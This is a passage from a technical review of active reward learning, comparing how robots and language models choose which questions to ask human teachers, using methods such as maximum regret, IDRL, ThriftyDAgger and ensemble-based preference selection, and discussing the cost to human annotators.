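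In the navigation task, a mobile robot had to cross a building with 18 areas that the user wanted it to use or avoid. The weights were equally inaccurate under both rules, but with maximum regret the robot found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions. With information gain, the median error reached zero after eight questions, but the average was still about 15 percent because some trials went badly.

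The percentages of correct answers come from the formula that generates the simulated user's choices. Maximum regret selects paths that do badly under each other's weights, so their costs usually differ a lot and the simulated user rarely confuses them, even though the method isn't designed to find easy questions. The teacher's accuracy affects how much the agent learns. If the agent considers both answers equally likely, a teacher who is right 94 percent of the time provides 0.67 bits of information per answer, compared with 0.37 bits from one who is right 84 percent of the time.

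The two rules sometimes chose from different sets of questions. In the driving tasks, maximum regret compared the best paths for 200 sets of weights, while information gain chose from 500,000 pairs of random paths. Wilde and colleagues report that letting information gain use the best paths made no difference. In the navigation task, both rules used the same 5 to 32 paths, and the simulated user was equally accurate under both. Better candidates or easier questions therefore can't explain maximum regret's advantage in that task, which makes this the strongest of the three results.

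When Lindner and colleagues included maximum regret in their 2021 tests of IDRL, it did worse on a version of the four-feature driving task than Wilde and colleagues had reported. The original code was not public, and the new version measured regret as a difference instead of a ratio because some rewards were negative. Lindner and colleagues could not determine what caused the discrepancy. Their own rule gave the best driving, but its lead over information gain was small, so this task does little to distinguish between the rules.

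The differences were larger on grids of 100 squares with random walls and 20 objects of ten kinds. The agent had to find the most valuable object it could reach, and could ask either for the reward of one square or for a comparison of two. Over 30 random versions, IDRL had lower regret than the other methods after the same number of questions. Its estimate of the reward across the whole grid was usually less accurate than theirs, because it had not asked about objects the agent could not reach.

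The clearest numbers come from a simulated robot that had to move forward along a corridor of 13 cells and stop at a goal. A program rated short clips of movement along the corridor. The table gives the robot's regret after 20 ratings. "Expected improvement" is a rule that selects clips likely to beat the best rating so far.

| Query rule | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
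| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, new candidate policies after every answer | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies drawn only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Information gain was no better here than asking at random. Under both rules, the robot spread its questions roughly evenly along the corridor. Under IDRL, it first asked about clips near its starting point, then about other parts of the corridor as its policy improved.

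Choosing the better questions required much more computation. A run with IDRL took about 40 hours, compared with two to three hours for the other rules. Drawing the candidate policies only once reduced this to about 20 hours for the swimming robot and 10 for the four-legged one, but lost much of the improvement. The extra computation is worthwhile only if the teacher's time is expensive compared with the computer's.

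### Using the answers in a new situation

An agent that learns only what it needs for one task may do badly on the next. Wilde and colleagues tested whether an agent's error in training predicts its error in other scenes. For each of 40 simulated drivers, they generated 200 estimates of the driver's preferences. They measured how good the resulting behaviour was in the original scene and in five others, where the second car started from a different position.

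Error in behaviour in the original scene had a correlation of 0.92 with error in the new scenes, while error in the weights had a correlation of only 0.28. In the task with more features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. An agent's performance in training therefore predicted how it would drive elsewhere much better than the accuracy of its weights did.

In the navigation task, neither kind of error predicted anything. Each feature describes one area of the building, so a robot that has learned to avoid one area on its way to a goal has learned nothing about the areas on other routes. In driving, features such as speed and distance from the other car matter in every scene. How far an agent can reuse its answers therefore depends partly on which features its designers use to describe the world.

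An agent can also take the new situation into account when it chooses its questions. Ellis and colleagues tested this in 2024 with the template that lets a designer specify how two reward functions should agree. They tried three kinds of agreement: predicting the same answers to comparisons, ranking behaviours the same way, and being close under EPIC, a standard distance between reward functions. The simulated teacher's answers matched the true reward about 95 percent of the time. They compared the template only with choosing questions by information gain about the reward's parameters.

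The first test used artificial data with 15 features, ten of which were distributed differently in the new setting. In the second test, a robot arm learned where to hold a spoon to feed a patient, and a different model of arm then had to use the same reward. In the third test, the agent asked about the quality of comments in a Reddit forum on veterinary questions, and the researchers checked whether it could judge comments in a philosophy forum. The comments were real, but the preferences were 50 random weightings of features such as readability and sentiment.

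The new rules did better than information gain in all three tests, by up to 85 percent. Ellis and colleagues scored each rule on the same kinds of agreement that the new rules aim for, which gives the new rules an advantage. However, the new rules also beat information gain on one another's measures. In the Reddit test, the rule that aimed to predict answers outperformed the ranking rule on the ranking measure. These measures compare reward functions, not the behaviour they lead to, so the results do not show how much regret the agent would have avoided.

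### When only a few places matter

Bajgar and colleagues directly compared risk-directed and information rules in 2025. They ran each rule on 16 random versions of each kind of grid. The teacher was Boltzmann-rational, and the agent knew how reliable the teacher was.

On grids of 100 squares, each with its own random reward, the agent always began in one of the same two squares. It asked for the right action in one square at a time. With the visit-weighted version of PAC-EIG, it reached zero regret by question 50. ActiveVaR, information gain about the reward, and unweighted PAC-EIG performed about the same as each other and clearly worse than the weighted version.

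On grids of 64 squares, where the agent could start anywhere, ActiveVaR and the new rules performed about equally well, and all led to lower regret than the older entropy rules. Asking about the reward improved the policy as much as asking about possible mistakes.

An agent that always starts from the same two squares may never enter most of the grid. ActiveVaR scores each square as if the agent might start there, so it can direct questions to squares where the agent would face uncertain and costly choices but never goes. Those squares have no effect on the agent's actual regret. When the agent may start anywhere, every square matters, and almost anything it learns about the rewards improves its policy.

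The two kinds of grid also differed in size, and the teacher was more reliable on the larger one, so the starting squares may not explain the whole contrast. The effect of the weighting is clearer, because PAC-EIG was tested with and without it on the same grids and with the same teacher.

A small example by Lindner and colleagues isolates a similar effect. An agent moves along a chain of 20 squares, and in the first ten, every action moves it right. Answers about those squares can't change its behaviour, but an agent that tries to learn every reward will ask about them anyway. With IDRL, the agent concentrated its questions on the squares where it had a choice and learned a better policy from fewer questions.

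In all these cases, the agent benefited from knowing which mistakes it was likely to have a chance to make. There is less evidence that it benefits from measuring how large those mistakes are. On the grids with two starting squares, ActiveVaR took the size of a possible loss into account and did no better than information gain about the reward. But rewards on these grids mostly lay between −10 and 10, and the main measure was average regret, so these tests were unlikely to reveal the benefit of a rule that protects against improbable disasters. Among the experiments described so far, only Brown and colleagues' barrier grid and table-setting tests measured worst-case loss, and none centred on a loss that was both very large and very unlikely, like the one from the unlabelled bottle.

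Bajgar and colleagues also tested the agent on the grid with a jail. The agent got stuck there under the action-entropy rule, but it found the best policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 versions under either of the new rules. Even on the 64-square grids without a jail, the agent made little progress under the action-entropy rule after about 50 questions, because it kept returning to squares where several actions were almost equally good.

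### Larger tasks and neural networks

In small grids, an agent can draw a good sample of reward functions from its posterior. This is much harder when the reward model is a neural network with thousands or millions of weights. A common substitute is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues used this method with mixed results.

Lindner and colleagues used a single network and kept a probability distribution only over the weights of its last layer. They tested this version of IDRL on eight standard simulated robots, with 1,400 comparisons and five runs for each. On average, the robots learned faster with IDRL than with random questions or information gain. IDRL was clearly better than the other methods for a one-legged hopping robot and about as good for a two-legged walker. It was worse than random questions for a running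 robot called HalfCheetah, even though the researchers had tuned its settings only on that task.

Some of IDRL's improvement came from having a wider choice of clips to ask about, since it can use clips of its candidate policies as well as clips of the current policy. Removing the extra clips usually made the results worse, but it improved them for a swimming robot. Lindner and colleagues suspect that much of the variation between tasks comes from which clips are available. IDRL took about 80 hours per run, four times as long as the other methods.

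In 2025, Feng, Jiang and colleagues, in *DUO*, proposed a cheaper way to keep questions relevant. Their method selects pairs of clips in three steps:

1. Favour past behaviour that the current policy would be likely to repeat.
2. Among pairs of clips from this behaviour, keep those on which three reward networks disagree most. If one network gives the first clip a 30 percent chance of being better and another gives it 80 percent, the pair scores 0.5.
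3. Group the remaining pairs by similarity and ask about one from each group.

The first step has a similar purpose to the visit weighting in PAC-EIG, because an answer about behaviour the agent has abandoned does little to improve its current policy. None of the steps estimates how much harm a wrong guess would do.

The experiments compared DUO with five other methods on three walking and running tasks and four robot-arm tasks. The teacher was a program that always gave the right answer. The budget ranged from 200 to 10,000 questions, and each result is an average of five runs. DUO did best on most tasks, but on one running task it fell slightly behind QPA, which also concentrates on recent behaviour. On the door-opening task, all the methods ended up about equally good, but DUO used about 2,760 questions, while the others used nearly their whole budget of at least 4,000. Removing any of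 DUO's three steps made the results worse.

DUO also spreads its questions over a longer part of the training, because its third step discards some of them. To check whether this alone explained its success, Feng and colleagues gave the other methods a similar schedule on a four-legged walking task. All of them improved, though DUO remained ahead. The timing of questions can therefore matter as well as their content, and a comparison of query rules that ignores timing may attribute to a rule gains that came from its schedule.

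The most recent work, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026), introduces PreferenceEKF, which estimates uncertainty by keeping a usable posterior over a neural network's weights. Describing how the uncertainties in 10,000 weights depend on one another takes a table of 100 million numbers. PreferenceEKF avoids this by first training the network on a few answers and recording the main directions in which its weights move. It then changes the weights only along those directions, so with 100 directions the table has 10,000 numbers.

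After each answer, the agent updates its beliefs with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. It can then draw as many reward networks as it needs and calculate the information gain of each possible question. By contrast, an agent that relies on disagreement between several networks has to train each of them on all the answers so far.

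Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways of estimating uncertainty, on two benchmarks of simulated control tasks. It needed no more questions than the best of them, and its confidence estimates matched its accuracy at least as well. It was also much faster, especially with large networks. But the policies trained on its reward models were only competitive with those from the other methods, so better reward estimates again did not guarantee better behaviour.

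Zhou and Biyik used the sampled networks to calculate information gain, but a designer could use the same sample to calculate VaR or CVaR. Those scores would be harder to trust because they depend on improbable reward functions, which lie in the tail of the posterior. PreferenceEKF approximates the posterior with a bell curve in a small part of the space of possible networks, and this approximation could be accurate in the middle but not in the tail. Bajgar and colleagues tried a different fast approximation on their grids and found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing questions.

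### What an artificial teacher cannot show

In Feng and colleagues' main experiments, the artificial teacher compares the exact rewards of two clips, so it always picks the better one, even if the clips would look identical to a person. Feng and colleagues point out that rules that favour pairs with a predicted preference near 50-50 do about as well in such tests as rules based on disagreement between networks. They expect the first kind of rule to do worse with people, because many of those pairs are hard to judge.

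Researchers can make an artificial teacher less perfect. B-Pref, a benchmark Lee and colleagues published in 2021, includes five types of irrational teacher, one of which gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability. Feng and colleagues tested DUO with all five. It did better than almost all its rivals, although QPA was slightly ahead when the teacher made random mistakes. This shows DUO can cope with the five kinds of error its designers knew about in advance.

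In many of the other experiments, the agent interprets answers with the same formula that the simulated teacher uses to produce them. Wilde and colleagues' simulations are a partial exception. Their agent assumed that the user had an 85 percent chance of answering each question correctly, but the simulated user made more mistakes when two paths were similar. Maximum regret worked well despite this mismatch.

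The formula may favour risk-directed rules, because it makes the teacher more accurate when more is at stake. A real passenger comparing two unfamiliar emergency manoeuvres may well choose the wrong one, even if it is far more dangerous. Wilde and colleagues recommend a study with real users to find out whether their method is practical.

Simulated mistakes are also usually independent, so an agent can reduce their effect by asking again. If a teacher is wrong 16 percent of the time, the majority of three independent answers is wrong only about 7 percent of the time. But a person who has misunderstood the task may give the same wrong answer each time, and the agent would become more confident in it. People can also change their minds about what they want during a session, while the program's reward function stays fixed.

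Artificial teachers also don't get tired. One of Feng and colleagues' robot-arm tasks had a budget of 10,000 questions. At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed, a person would take between 8 and 14 hours to answer them all. The program's answers don't get less reliable over that many questions, so the experiment can't show whether a rule that selects harder questions would tire a person sooner.

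Feng and colleagues did run one small test with a human teacher. A single person, already familiar with the task, trained a simulated four-legged robot to stand up and wave a hind leg. After 150 questions chosen by DUO, the robot succeeded in all ten trials. After 150 chosen by PEBBLE, the method DUO is based on, it could hardly stand.

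## What questions cost the people who answer them

Unlike an artificial teacher, which answers at once and has no other tasks, a person who supervises a robot usually has other work, and every request for help interrupts it. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) developed *ThriftyDAgger*, a method for deciding when a robot should interrupt, and tested it on people who were busy with something else.

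ThriftyDAgger is a form of imitation learning, in which the robot copies what a person does instead of inferring a reward function. The robot starts with a few dozen demonstrations and then works by itself. When it needs help, it hands control to a human supervisor, who steers it for a while. The robot then adds the supervisor's actions to its training data.

### The price of an interruption

Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

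burden = C × (L + I)

C is the expected number of switches to human control during one attempt at the task. L is the delay each switch causes, including the delay from switching back. I is the average number of actions the supervisor takes before the robot resumes. L and I are in time steps, with one action per step.

Suppose each switch causes a delay of 10 steps. A robot that asks for help five times, for four actions each time, imposes a burden of 5 × (10 + 4) = 70. One that asks twice, for 15 actions each time, imposes a burden of 2 × (10 + 15) = 50, although the supervisor performs 30 actions instead of 20. If each switch caused a delay of less than about 3 steps, the first robot would impose the smaller burden.

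The robot asks for help when a state is unfamiliar or when its estimated chance of success is low. It has five neural networks, each trained on a different sample of the supervisor's actions, and it measures novelty by how much their proposed actions vary. A separate network estimates the probability that the robot will reach its goal from its current state, and the risk is 1 minus that estimate. Asking for help when the risk is high covers familiar situations that need precision, such as bringing a spoon close to someone's mouth.

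The supervisor only has to set a budget, which is the share of time steps at which the robot may ask, and the thresholds for these triggers follow from it. With a budget of 1 percent, the robot asks when a state is more novel than 99 percent of the states it has visited, or riskier than 99 percent of them. The two triggers together can exceed the budget. In a simulation with that budget, novelty triggered requests on 1.15 percent of steps and risk on 0.79 percent.

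The robot takes control back only when its own proposed action is close to what the supervisor is doing and the estimated risk is below the median for the states it has visited. This test is stricter than the one for handing control over. If the robot used the same threshold in both directions, it would pass control back and forth whenever it was near the limit. The stricter test makes interventions longer but less frequent.

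"Risk" here means the risk of failing a known task. The robot is certain of its goal and can check whether it has reached it. If it misunderstood what people wanted but carried out the wrong task smoothly, this measure of risk would stay low and the robot would not ask.

### Three robots and a card game

Hoque and colleagues asked 10 people to supervise three simulated robots, each of which had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. A chime sounded when a robot needed help. Between requests, the participants played Concentration, a game of finding matching pairs among face-down cards.

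Each participant also tried three older methods. With SafeDAgger, the robot asks for help when it predicts that its action would differ too much from the supervisor's. LazyDAgger uses the same prediction but encourages longer interventions. With HG-DAgger, the participants watched all three robots and decided themselves when to step in, so they had no time for the card game.

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Card pairs found | Robot tasks completed |
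|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 | 5.1 |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | no card game | 5.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 | 9.2 |

With ThriftyDAgger, participants found 58 percent more pairs than with the next best method, and the robots completed 80 percent more tasks.

The participants then rated their mental demand and frustration from 1 to 5 on a standard workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. The ratings for ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger were similar, so the improvement in performance did not clearly make the work feel easier. Mental demand and frustration were both significantly higher for SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger.

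With SafeDAgger, participants were frustrated because they could make little progress in the game and felt that the robots kept asking for help in very similar situations. HG-DAgger let them decide when to help, but they found it cumbersome to keep track of three robots at once. Someone with a single robot would have much less to watch, so this doesn't show that people dislike being in control.

The budget limits how often the robot asks for help, but not how long each intervention lasts. In a separate simulation, a person helped train one robot with each method for 10,000 steps. The person intervened 84 times with ThriftyDAgger and 82 times with LazyDAgger, but performed about 4,150 actions with ThriftyDAgger and about 1,000 with LazyDAgger. The robot trained with ThriftyDAgger later succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 48 for LazyDAgger.

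When Hoque and colleagues removed the risk estimate from ThriftyDAgger, the success rate fell to 49 in 100, and they conclude that the estimate is critical. But without it the person performed only about 940 actions, because the robot took control back sooner. Some of the difference may come from the full version having more than four times as much human steering to copy, rather than from asking in riskier places.

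### Questions that are hard to answer

The burden formula counts a difficult action the same as an easy one. In practice, a difficult question takes more effort to answer, and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal, a popular rule that Sadigh and colleagues had used. Volume removal favours the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate reward functions. For a choice between A and B, its score is

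1 − p̄(A)² − p̄(B)²

where p̄(A) and p̄(B) are the average predicted probabilities of the two answers. The highest possible score is ½, when both probabilities are ½. A question that splits the candidates perfectly in half gets this score, but so does a choice between two identical behaviours. The first provides 1 bit of information and the second provides none. Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal works in practice only because the computer's search usually stops before it finds the identical pair.

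Fifteen participants used two simulators, one of a car and one of a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 worked with a real robot arm that reached around obstacles. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in a random order and without knowing which rule had chosen them. In all three tasks, people found the information gain questions significantly easier. With volume removal, they saw several pairs of behaviours that they could not tell apart. In the two simulators, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned through information gain.

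Neither rule accounts for how bad a mistake would be. Maximum regret does, and it also tended to avoid near ties in simulation, but this study did not include it.

Another remedy is to let people decline to choose. Bıyık and colleagues added an "About Equal" answer to their model of the teacher:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

The formula for B is the same with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability goes to "About Equal". Here δ is the smallest difference the person can perceive. With δ = 1, someone who sees two equally good behaviours answers "About Equal" 46 percent of the time. If A is better by three points, the person picks A 88 percent of the time, "About Equal" 10 percent and B 2 percent. Without the "About Equal" option, the standard model predicts a wrong answer in 5 percent of such cases. In simulations the option consistently reduced wrong answers, but the study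 with people did not include it.

### Questions without a context

Before answering, a person also has to work out what the question is about. Cui and Niekum argue in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* that people aren't used to naming the best action in a single state taken out of context. This matters for risk-directed rules such as ActiveVaR, whose basic form requires people to do this.

Cui and Niekum instead ask the person to critique the robot's behaviour. If the robot does well for 12 steps and badly for 8, the person can label all 20 with a single mark at the turning point. The robot shows only paths that would be optimal under some plausible reward function, because choosing the most informative action at each step could produce a path that wanders back and forth and makes no sense to anyone watching. Cui and Niekum tested the method in simulation, so their claim about what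 people find intuitive is still untested.

Bıyık and colleagues suggest making comparisons simpler by charging for complexity. Their penalty is

cost = ε − (largest difference in any feature) + (second-largest difference)

where ε is a constant. Two drives that differ by 3 units in speed and 0.5 in distance from other cars cost ε − 2.5. If they differed by 3 units in speed and 2.5 in distance, the cost would be ε − 0.5, because the person would have to weigh one difference against the other. Used as the penalty in their stopping rule, this cost gave close to the best possible balance of information and cost in simulations with 100 artificial users, but it remains to be seen whether people find the cheaper questions easier.

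### Questions that are distressing

Participants in these studies answered questions about rings, cars and baskets. People who judge the output of a language model may have to read about violence or abuse, and doing this all day can harm them. Risk-directed querying could make this worse, because the situations where a mistake would do the most harm are often the most disturbing to read about.

Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers are disturbing. Someone who reads 500 random answers a day sees about five of them. If a query rule selected answers so that half were disturbing, the same person would see 250, for the same number of labels and hours of work. The burden formula would give the same result in both cases because it counts only switches and time. The number of labels, which most experiments use to measure human effort, would also be the same.

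A designer could penalize the agent for asking questions that distress the people who answer them. The agent would then ask fewer disturbing questions, but it would also learn less about the cases in which it could do the most harm. If the answers are needed, somebody has to read the material, but the developer can limit how much of it each person reads and get their consent first.

### Pricing the form of a question

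An agent can often get similar information in a more or less demanding way. Callaghan (2023), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, describes INQUIRE, a system that chooses among four kinds of question. It finds the most informative question of each kind and then compares them by

score = information gain / log(cost)

Callaghan set the costs at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes-or-no judgement. When all four kinds of feedback had the same cost, in three of the four simulated tasks the robot asked for one demonstration and then relied mostly on comparisons. It asked more yes-or-no questions when the costs differed.

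The logarithm understates how much more effort some questions take than others. A demonstration is assigned four times the effort of a yes-or-no question, but it needs to provide only 1.86 times as much information to get the same score. That figure also depends on the unit of effort. If Callaghan had doubled all four effort values, it would have fallen to 1.6, even though the teacher's work would be the same. The values are also assumptions, because the teacher was a program that always gave the best answer.

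Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, add the possibility that a person won't answer. Their robot learns which of its actions have side effects, and whether these are mild or severe. It groups similar situations, asks more often about groups where its predictions were wrong, and picks the format f with the highest score:

score(f) = ψ(f) / (V(f) × C(f)) + √(log t / n(f))

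Here ψ is the probability that the person will respond in that format, C is the cost, t is the number of rounds so far, and n is how many times the robot has received an answer in that format. Anand and Saisubramanian call V the information gain, but they calculate it as the gap between the person's labels and the robot's predictions after training. A small V therefore means the robot learned well from that format, which is why the formula divides by it.

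Suppose a person answers 90 percent of requests to approve or reject an action, at a cost of 1, and 60 percent of requests to correct one, at a cost of 3. If V is 0.2 for approvals and 0.05 for corrections, the first part of the score is 4.5 for approvals and 4.0 for corrections. After 20 rounds with 15 approvals and two corrections, the second part adds 0.4 to approvals and 1.2 to corrections, because the robot has tried corrections less often. The totals are 4.9 and 5.2, so the robot asks for a correction.

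*Adaptive querying* was first tested only in simulation. A later version, *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), reports a study in which 30 people taught a real robot arm to deliver a toy and a box without hitting fragile objects. The participants first practised each feedback format and rated how much effort it took and how likely they would be to respond, so the burden assigned to each format came from their own ratings. They then taught the robot under four methods.

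| Method | Penalty for side effects | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive format, selected situations | 3.83 | 2.34 |
| Format chosen by information gain and the person's estimated reliability | 5.00 | 2.64 |
| Demonstrations only, selected situations | 10.50 | 2.56 |
| Adaptive format, random situations | 11.55 | 2.26 |

The full method led to the lowest penalty, but its lead over the second method is about the size of its own standard error, 1.21. The evidence that the full method saves people effort is weaker. Workload differed significantly only between the second method and the one that asked about random situations. People found answering questions about random situations the least work, and those answers taught the robot the least.

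Participants rated the workload of approvals at 2.11 and demonstrations at 2.62, the only significant difference between any two formats. Callaghan assumes a much larger gap in costs, though a workload rating does not measure time.

All these methods weigh effort against information. When information is measured in bits, the designer has to choose how many bits justify a minute of someone's time, with no natural basis for the choice. The value of information is measured in the same units as the agent's reward, so the designer only has to decide how much reward a minute of someone's time is worth.

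### Choosing whom to ask

Teachers also differ in price and reliability. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers of language models usually treat all their feedback as if it came from one person, although annotators and researchers in three well-known projects disagreed 23 to 37 percent of the time.

In one model, the agent chooses at every step whether to act, which earns a reward it cannot see, or to pay a teacher to compare two randomly chosen items. Each teacher has a price and a reliability β. The agent maximises its total reward minus what it pays, so it should ask only if the answer is likely to increase its reward by more than the price. It plans by simulating possible sequences of actions and answers.

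A less reliable teacher is sometimes more useful. Suppose the agent knows that A is better than B but not whether the gap is 1 point or 3. A nearly perfect teacher picks A every time in both cases, so the answers don't show which gap is right. A teacher with β = 1 picks A 73 percent of the time if the gap is 1 and 95 percent of the time if it is 3, so the share of mistakes gradually reveals the size of the gap. The agent needs to know that size to judge how harmful a wrong choice would be.

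Freedman and colleagues tested their method on a program that recommends conferences to a student and can ask three simulated professors which kinds of paper are relevant. The method earned more than methods that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. It also did better when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random. The first comparison gave the new method an advantage, because the fixed-period methods learned from a professor with β = 0.01. In the paper's main example, that professor would recognise the better of the two most different kinds of paper only 52 percent of the time.

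In a second application, the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests in a simulated vaccine trial. Vaccinating people at random without testing anyone earned slightly more reward than the new method, probably because tests were expensive, but it didn't identify the best vaccine. Whether a question is worth asking therefore depends on how long people will use the answer.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) covers a simpler case, in which the agent knows every teacher's error rate in advance and decides only whom to ask. Both papers draw questions at random, but either method could be combined with a rule for choosing the questions.

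For the household robot with the unlabelled bottle, a perfect answer was worth 0.9 points, and an answer from someone who errs one time in ten was worth 0.71. The robot should therefore give up as much as 0.19 extra points to ask the perfect teacher. For the snack, the difference is only 0.10. If the better teacher requires an extra 0.15 points, the robot should ask that teacher about the bottle and the less accurate one about the snack.

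This reasoning assumes, as Freedman and colleagues do, that all teachers want the same thing and differ only in how often they make mistakes. If two teachers have different values, the agent will treat one of them as unreliable.

### Stakes against uncertainty with real people

The user studies above had between 10 and 30 participants, and none compared a rule based on regret with one based on information gain. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) offers the closest comparison, in which 22 people guided a simulated car on a crowded motorway.

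The car did not know which lane and speed its passenger preferred. At any moment it could ask the passenger to choose between two actions, such as slowing down and moving right to overtake. Under the main method, it estimated how much each possible question would improve its next decision, and asked the best one if its value exceeded a threshold. This is the value of information, calculated for the current moment only. (The formula in the paper takes the maximum over actions inside the average over preferences, which would make every question worth exactly zero. The description in the text is the standard one.)

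Under the uncertainty rule, the car requested feedback whenever its estimate of its best action's value was very uncertain, and offered its two best actions as the choices. A third version requested feedback at random times.

| | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Same question repeated at once | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| "Asked at important decision points" (1 to 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
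| "Drove in the way I wanted" (1 to 7) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Deviation from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |

When the car used the value of information to decide when to ask, it asked fewer questions than under the uncertainty rule, kept closer to the preferred speed, and asked at moments that people considered more important. All three differences were statistically significant. The two rules did not differ significantly in how well people thought the car drove or in how well it kept to the preferred lane.

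The result supports choosing questions by their effect on decisions, but the competing rule was weak. It measured how unsure the car was without considering whether an answer would reduce that uncertainty, so most of its questions were repeats. Choosing questions by information gain would have avoided many of these repeats. The value of information also concerns average performance, so the study provides little evidence about rules such as CVaR that focus on rare disasters.

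Myers and colleagues assume that people answer immediately, and acknowledge that this may be unrealistic in city traffic. They suggest that the car could predict several steps ahead which question will be worth asking, giving the passenger more time to think. The extra time would matter most for high-stakes questions, which may arise when there is least time to answer.

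## Selected against random comparisons in language-model training

A language model trained on human preferences needs far more answers than a robot does. Gleave and Irving (2022) estimate in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, take more than four years of full-time work. A query rule that achieved the same result with a tenth of the comparisons would save most of that time. Researchers usually test such a rule against random selection, which takes almost no computation and covers the whole range of prompts.

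### Where a choice enters

In this setting, a query is a prompt and two answers to it. Developers can choose the prompts, the two answers to show, and how often to update the model as labels come in. The answers often come from the model itself, so if it never changes during labelling, developers spend the whole budget comparing answers that only an early version would give. Developers who care about several qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty, can also choose which one to ask about. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) treats each combination of a pair and a quality as a separate query, because labelling every pair for every quality multiplies the cost.

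In the standard pipeline, developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model write answers that the reward model scores highly.

A widely used method that skips the reward model is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. In effect, the language model serves as its own reward model, with an implicit reward for each answer of

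c × log( probability of the answer now / its probability under the starting model )

where c is a constant.

With a separate reward model, a label only has to provide information about what people prefer. Under DPO, the language model also learns to imitate or avoid the labelled answers themselves, so a pair can be useful even if its label is easy to predict.

### Estimating what a reward model does not know

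Many query rules estimate the reward model's epistemic uncertainty by measuring disagreement within an ensemble, a set of reward models trained from different random starting weights or on different samples of the data. Suppose half the ensemble gives the first answer a 90 percent chance of being preferred and the other half gives it 10 percent. The variance of these predictions is 0.16, and a label would help show which half is right. If every member predicts 50 percent, the variance is 0, because they all rate the two answers as equally good.

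Training many large models takes a lot of compute, so an epistemic neural network attaches many small networks to one shared language model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 of them, which add less than 5 percent to the number of parameters. Each small network adds the output of a part with fixed random weights to the output of a part that learns. With enough similar training data, the learned parts compensate for the random ones and the 100 predictions converge, but on unfamiliar answers the predictions still differ because of the random parts.

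Comparisons don't fix the absolute level of the rewards, so one network's rewards can all be higher than another's even if the two give the same result for every comparison. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, add a penalty that pulls all rewards towards zero to avoid counting this shift as uncertainty.

A query rule magnifies errors in these estimates because it picks the highest-scoring pair from many candidates. Suppose that, on average, one pair in 100 gets a falsely high score that exceeds all the correct ones. Random choice picks such a pair 1 percent of the time, while a rule that takes the highest-scoring of 100 randomly drawn pairs picks one 63 percent of the time.

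Gleave and Irving's experiments show that selecting comparisons with a poor estimate of uncertainty can be no better than selecting them at random. They fine-tuned a language model with 417 million parameters on comparisons that people had made between summaries of Reddit posts. Their program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and chose one to learn from, until it had used 4,096. They tried three rules for choosing. One took the comparison whose predicted outcome was closest to 50-50, another took the one on which the ensemble disagreed most, and the third took the one to which a randomly chosen ensemble member gave the highest reward. Over five runs, none of the rules led to significantly better predictions than random choice.

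To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a model on the full dataset, treated its predictions as the truth, and checked whether the ensemble's members disagreed most where its predictions were most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, so disagreement accounted for at most about 13 percent of the variation in how the errors ranked. The ensemble's predicted probabilities were well calibrated overall, but its disagreement was a poor guide to where more data would help.

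They suspect the members were too similar because all started from the same pretrained model. They also note that their test may underestimate the benefit of selection, since the program could only choose from existing pairs of summaries, not generate more informative ones. *RewardUQ* later compared several ways of estimating uncertainty and found that the reward model's size and starting point had the largest effect on performance. Most earlier projects had started from a general-purpose language model and could have done better with one already tuned to predict rewards.

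### Separating selection from continuous updating

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters in four ways. The labels came from a simulated person, which was a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback.

| Method | When the model changes | Which two answers the person compares |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | After all the labels are in | Two random answers from the starting model |
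| Periodic | After every 25,600 labels | Two random answers from the latest model |
| Online | After every 64 labels | Two chosen at random from 16 by the latest model |
| Information-directed | After every 64 labels | The two of 16 on which the small networks disagree most |

The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to reach a win rate that took the offline method 200,000. The win rate is the probability that the simulated person prefers the trained model's answer to the starting model's, averaged over 1,000 new prompts.

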